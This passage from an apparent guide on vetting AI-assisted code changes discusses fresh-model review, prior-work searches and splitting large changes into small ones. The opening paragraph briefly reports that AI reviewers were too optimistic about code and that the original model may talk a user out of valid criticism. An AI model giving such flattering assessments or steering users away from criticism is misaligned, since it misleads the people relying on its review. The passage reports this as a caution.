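The same guide suggests showing the work to a fresh model, with memory turned off and no hint that the work is the user's own. It also warns against taking the criticism back to the first model, which may persuade the user to dismiss it. This advice is sensible, but the guide offers no experiment to support it. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had not written the code either, and they were still too optimistic, though less so when asked to look for bugs. A fresh model is therefore more useful for finding a specific objection that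 the owner can turn into a test, such as "this returns old results after a deletion", than for giving a verdict.

A search for prior work is most informative when it finds something. If it shows that the caching method already exists, the owner may get a well-tested library instead of untested code. Finding nothing is weak evidence that a method is new. The AI Scientist's search, for example, missed that micro-batching already existed. Web search also didn't make o4-mini a good judge of novelty in the study by Bao and colleagues.

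The support for asking for a smaller change comes mostly from experience. GitHub's *The executive's guide* recommends small changes because large pull requests are hard to review well. Agents fail more often when a repair consists of many scattered edits, but such repairs may also be harder, so this doesn't prove that splitting one up makes it safer. Splitting it up does make a failure easier to trace. The owner could first accept only the tests and the timing code, then add the cache for one kind of search and extend it to the others if the results are still correct.
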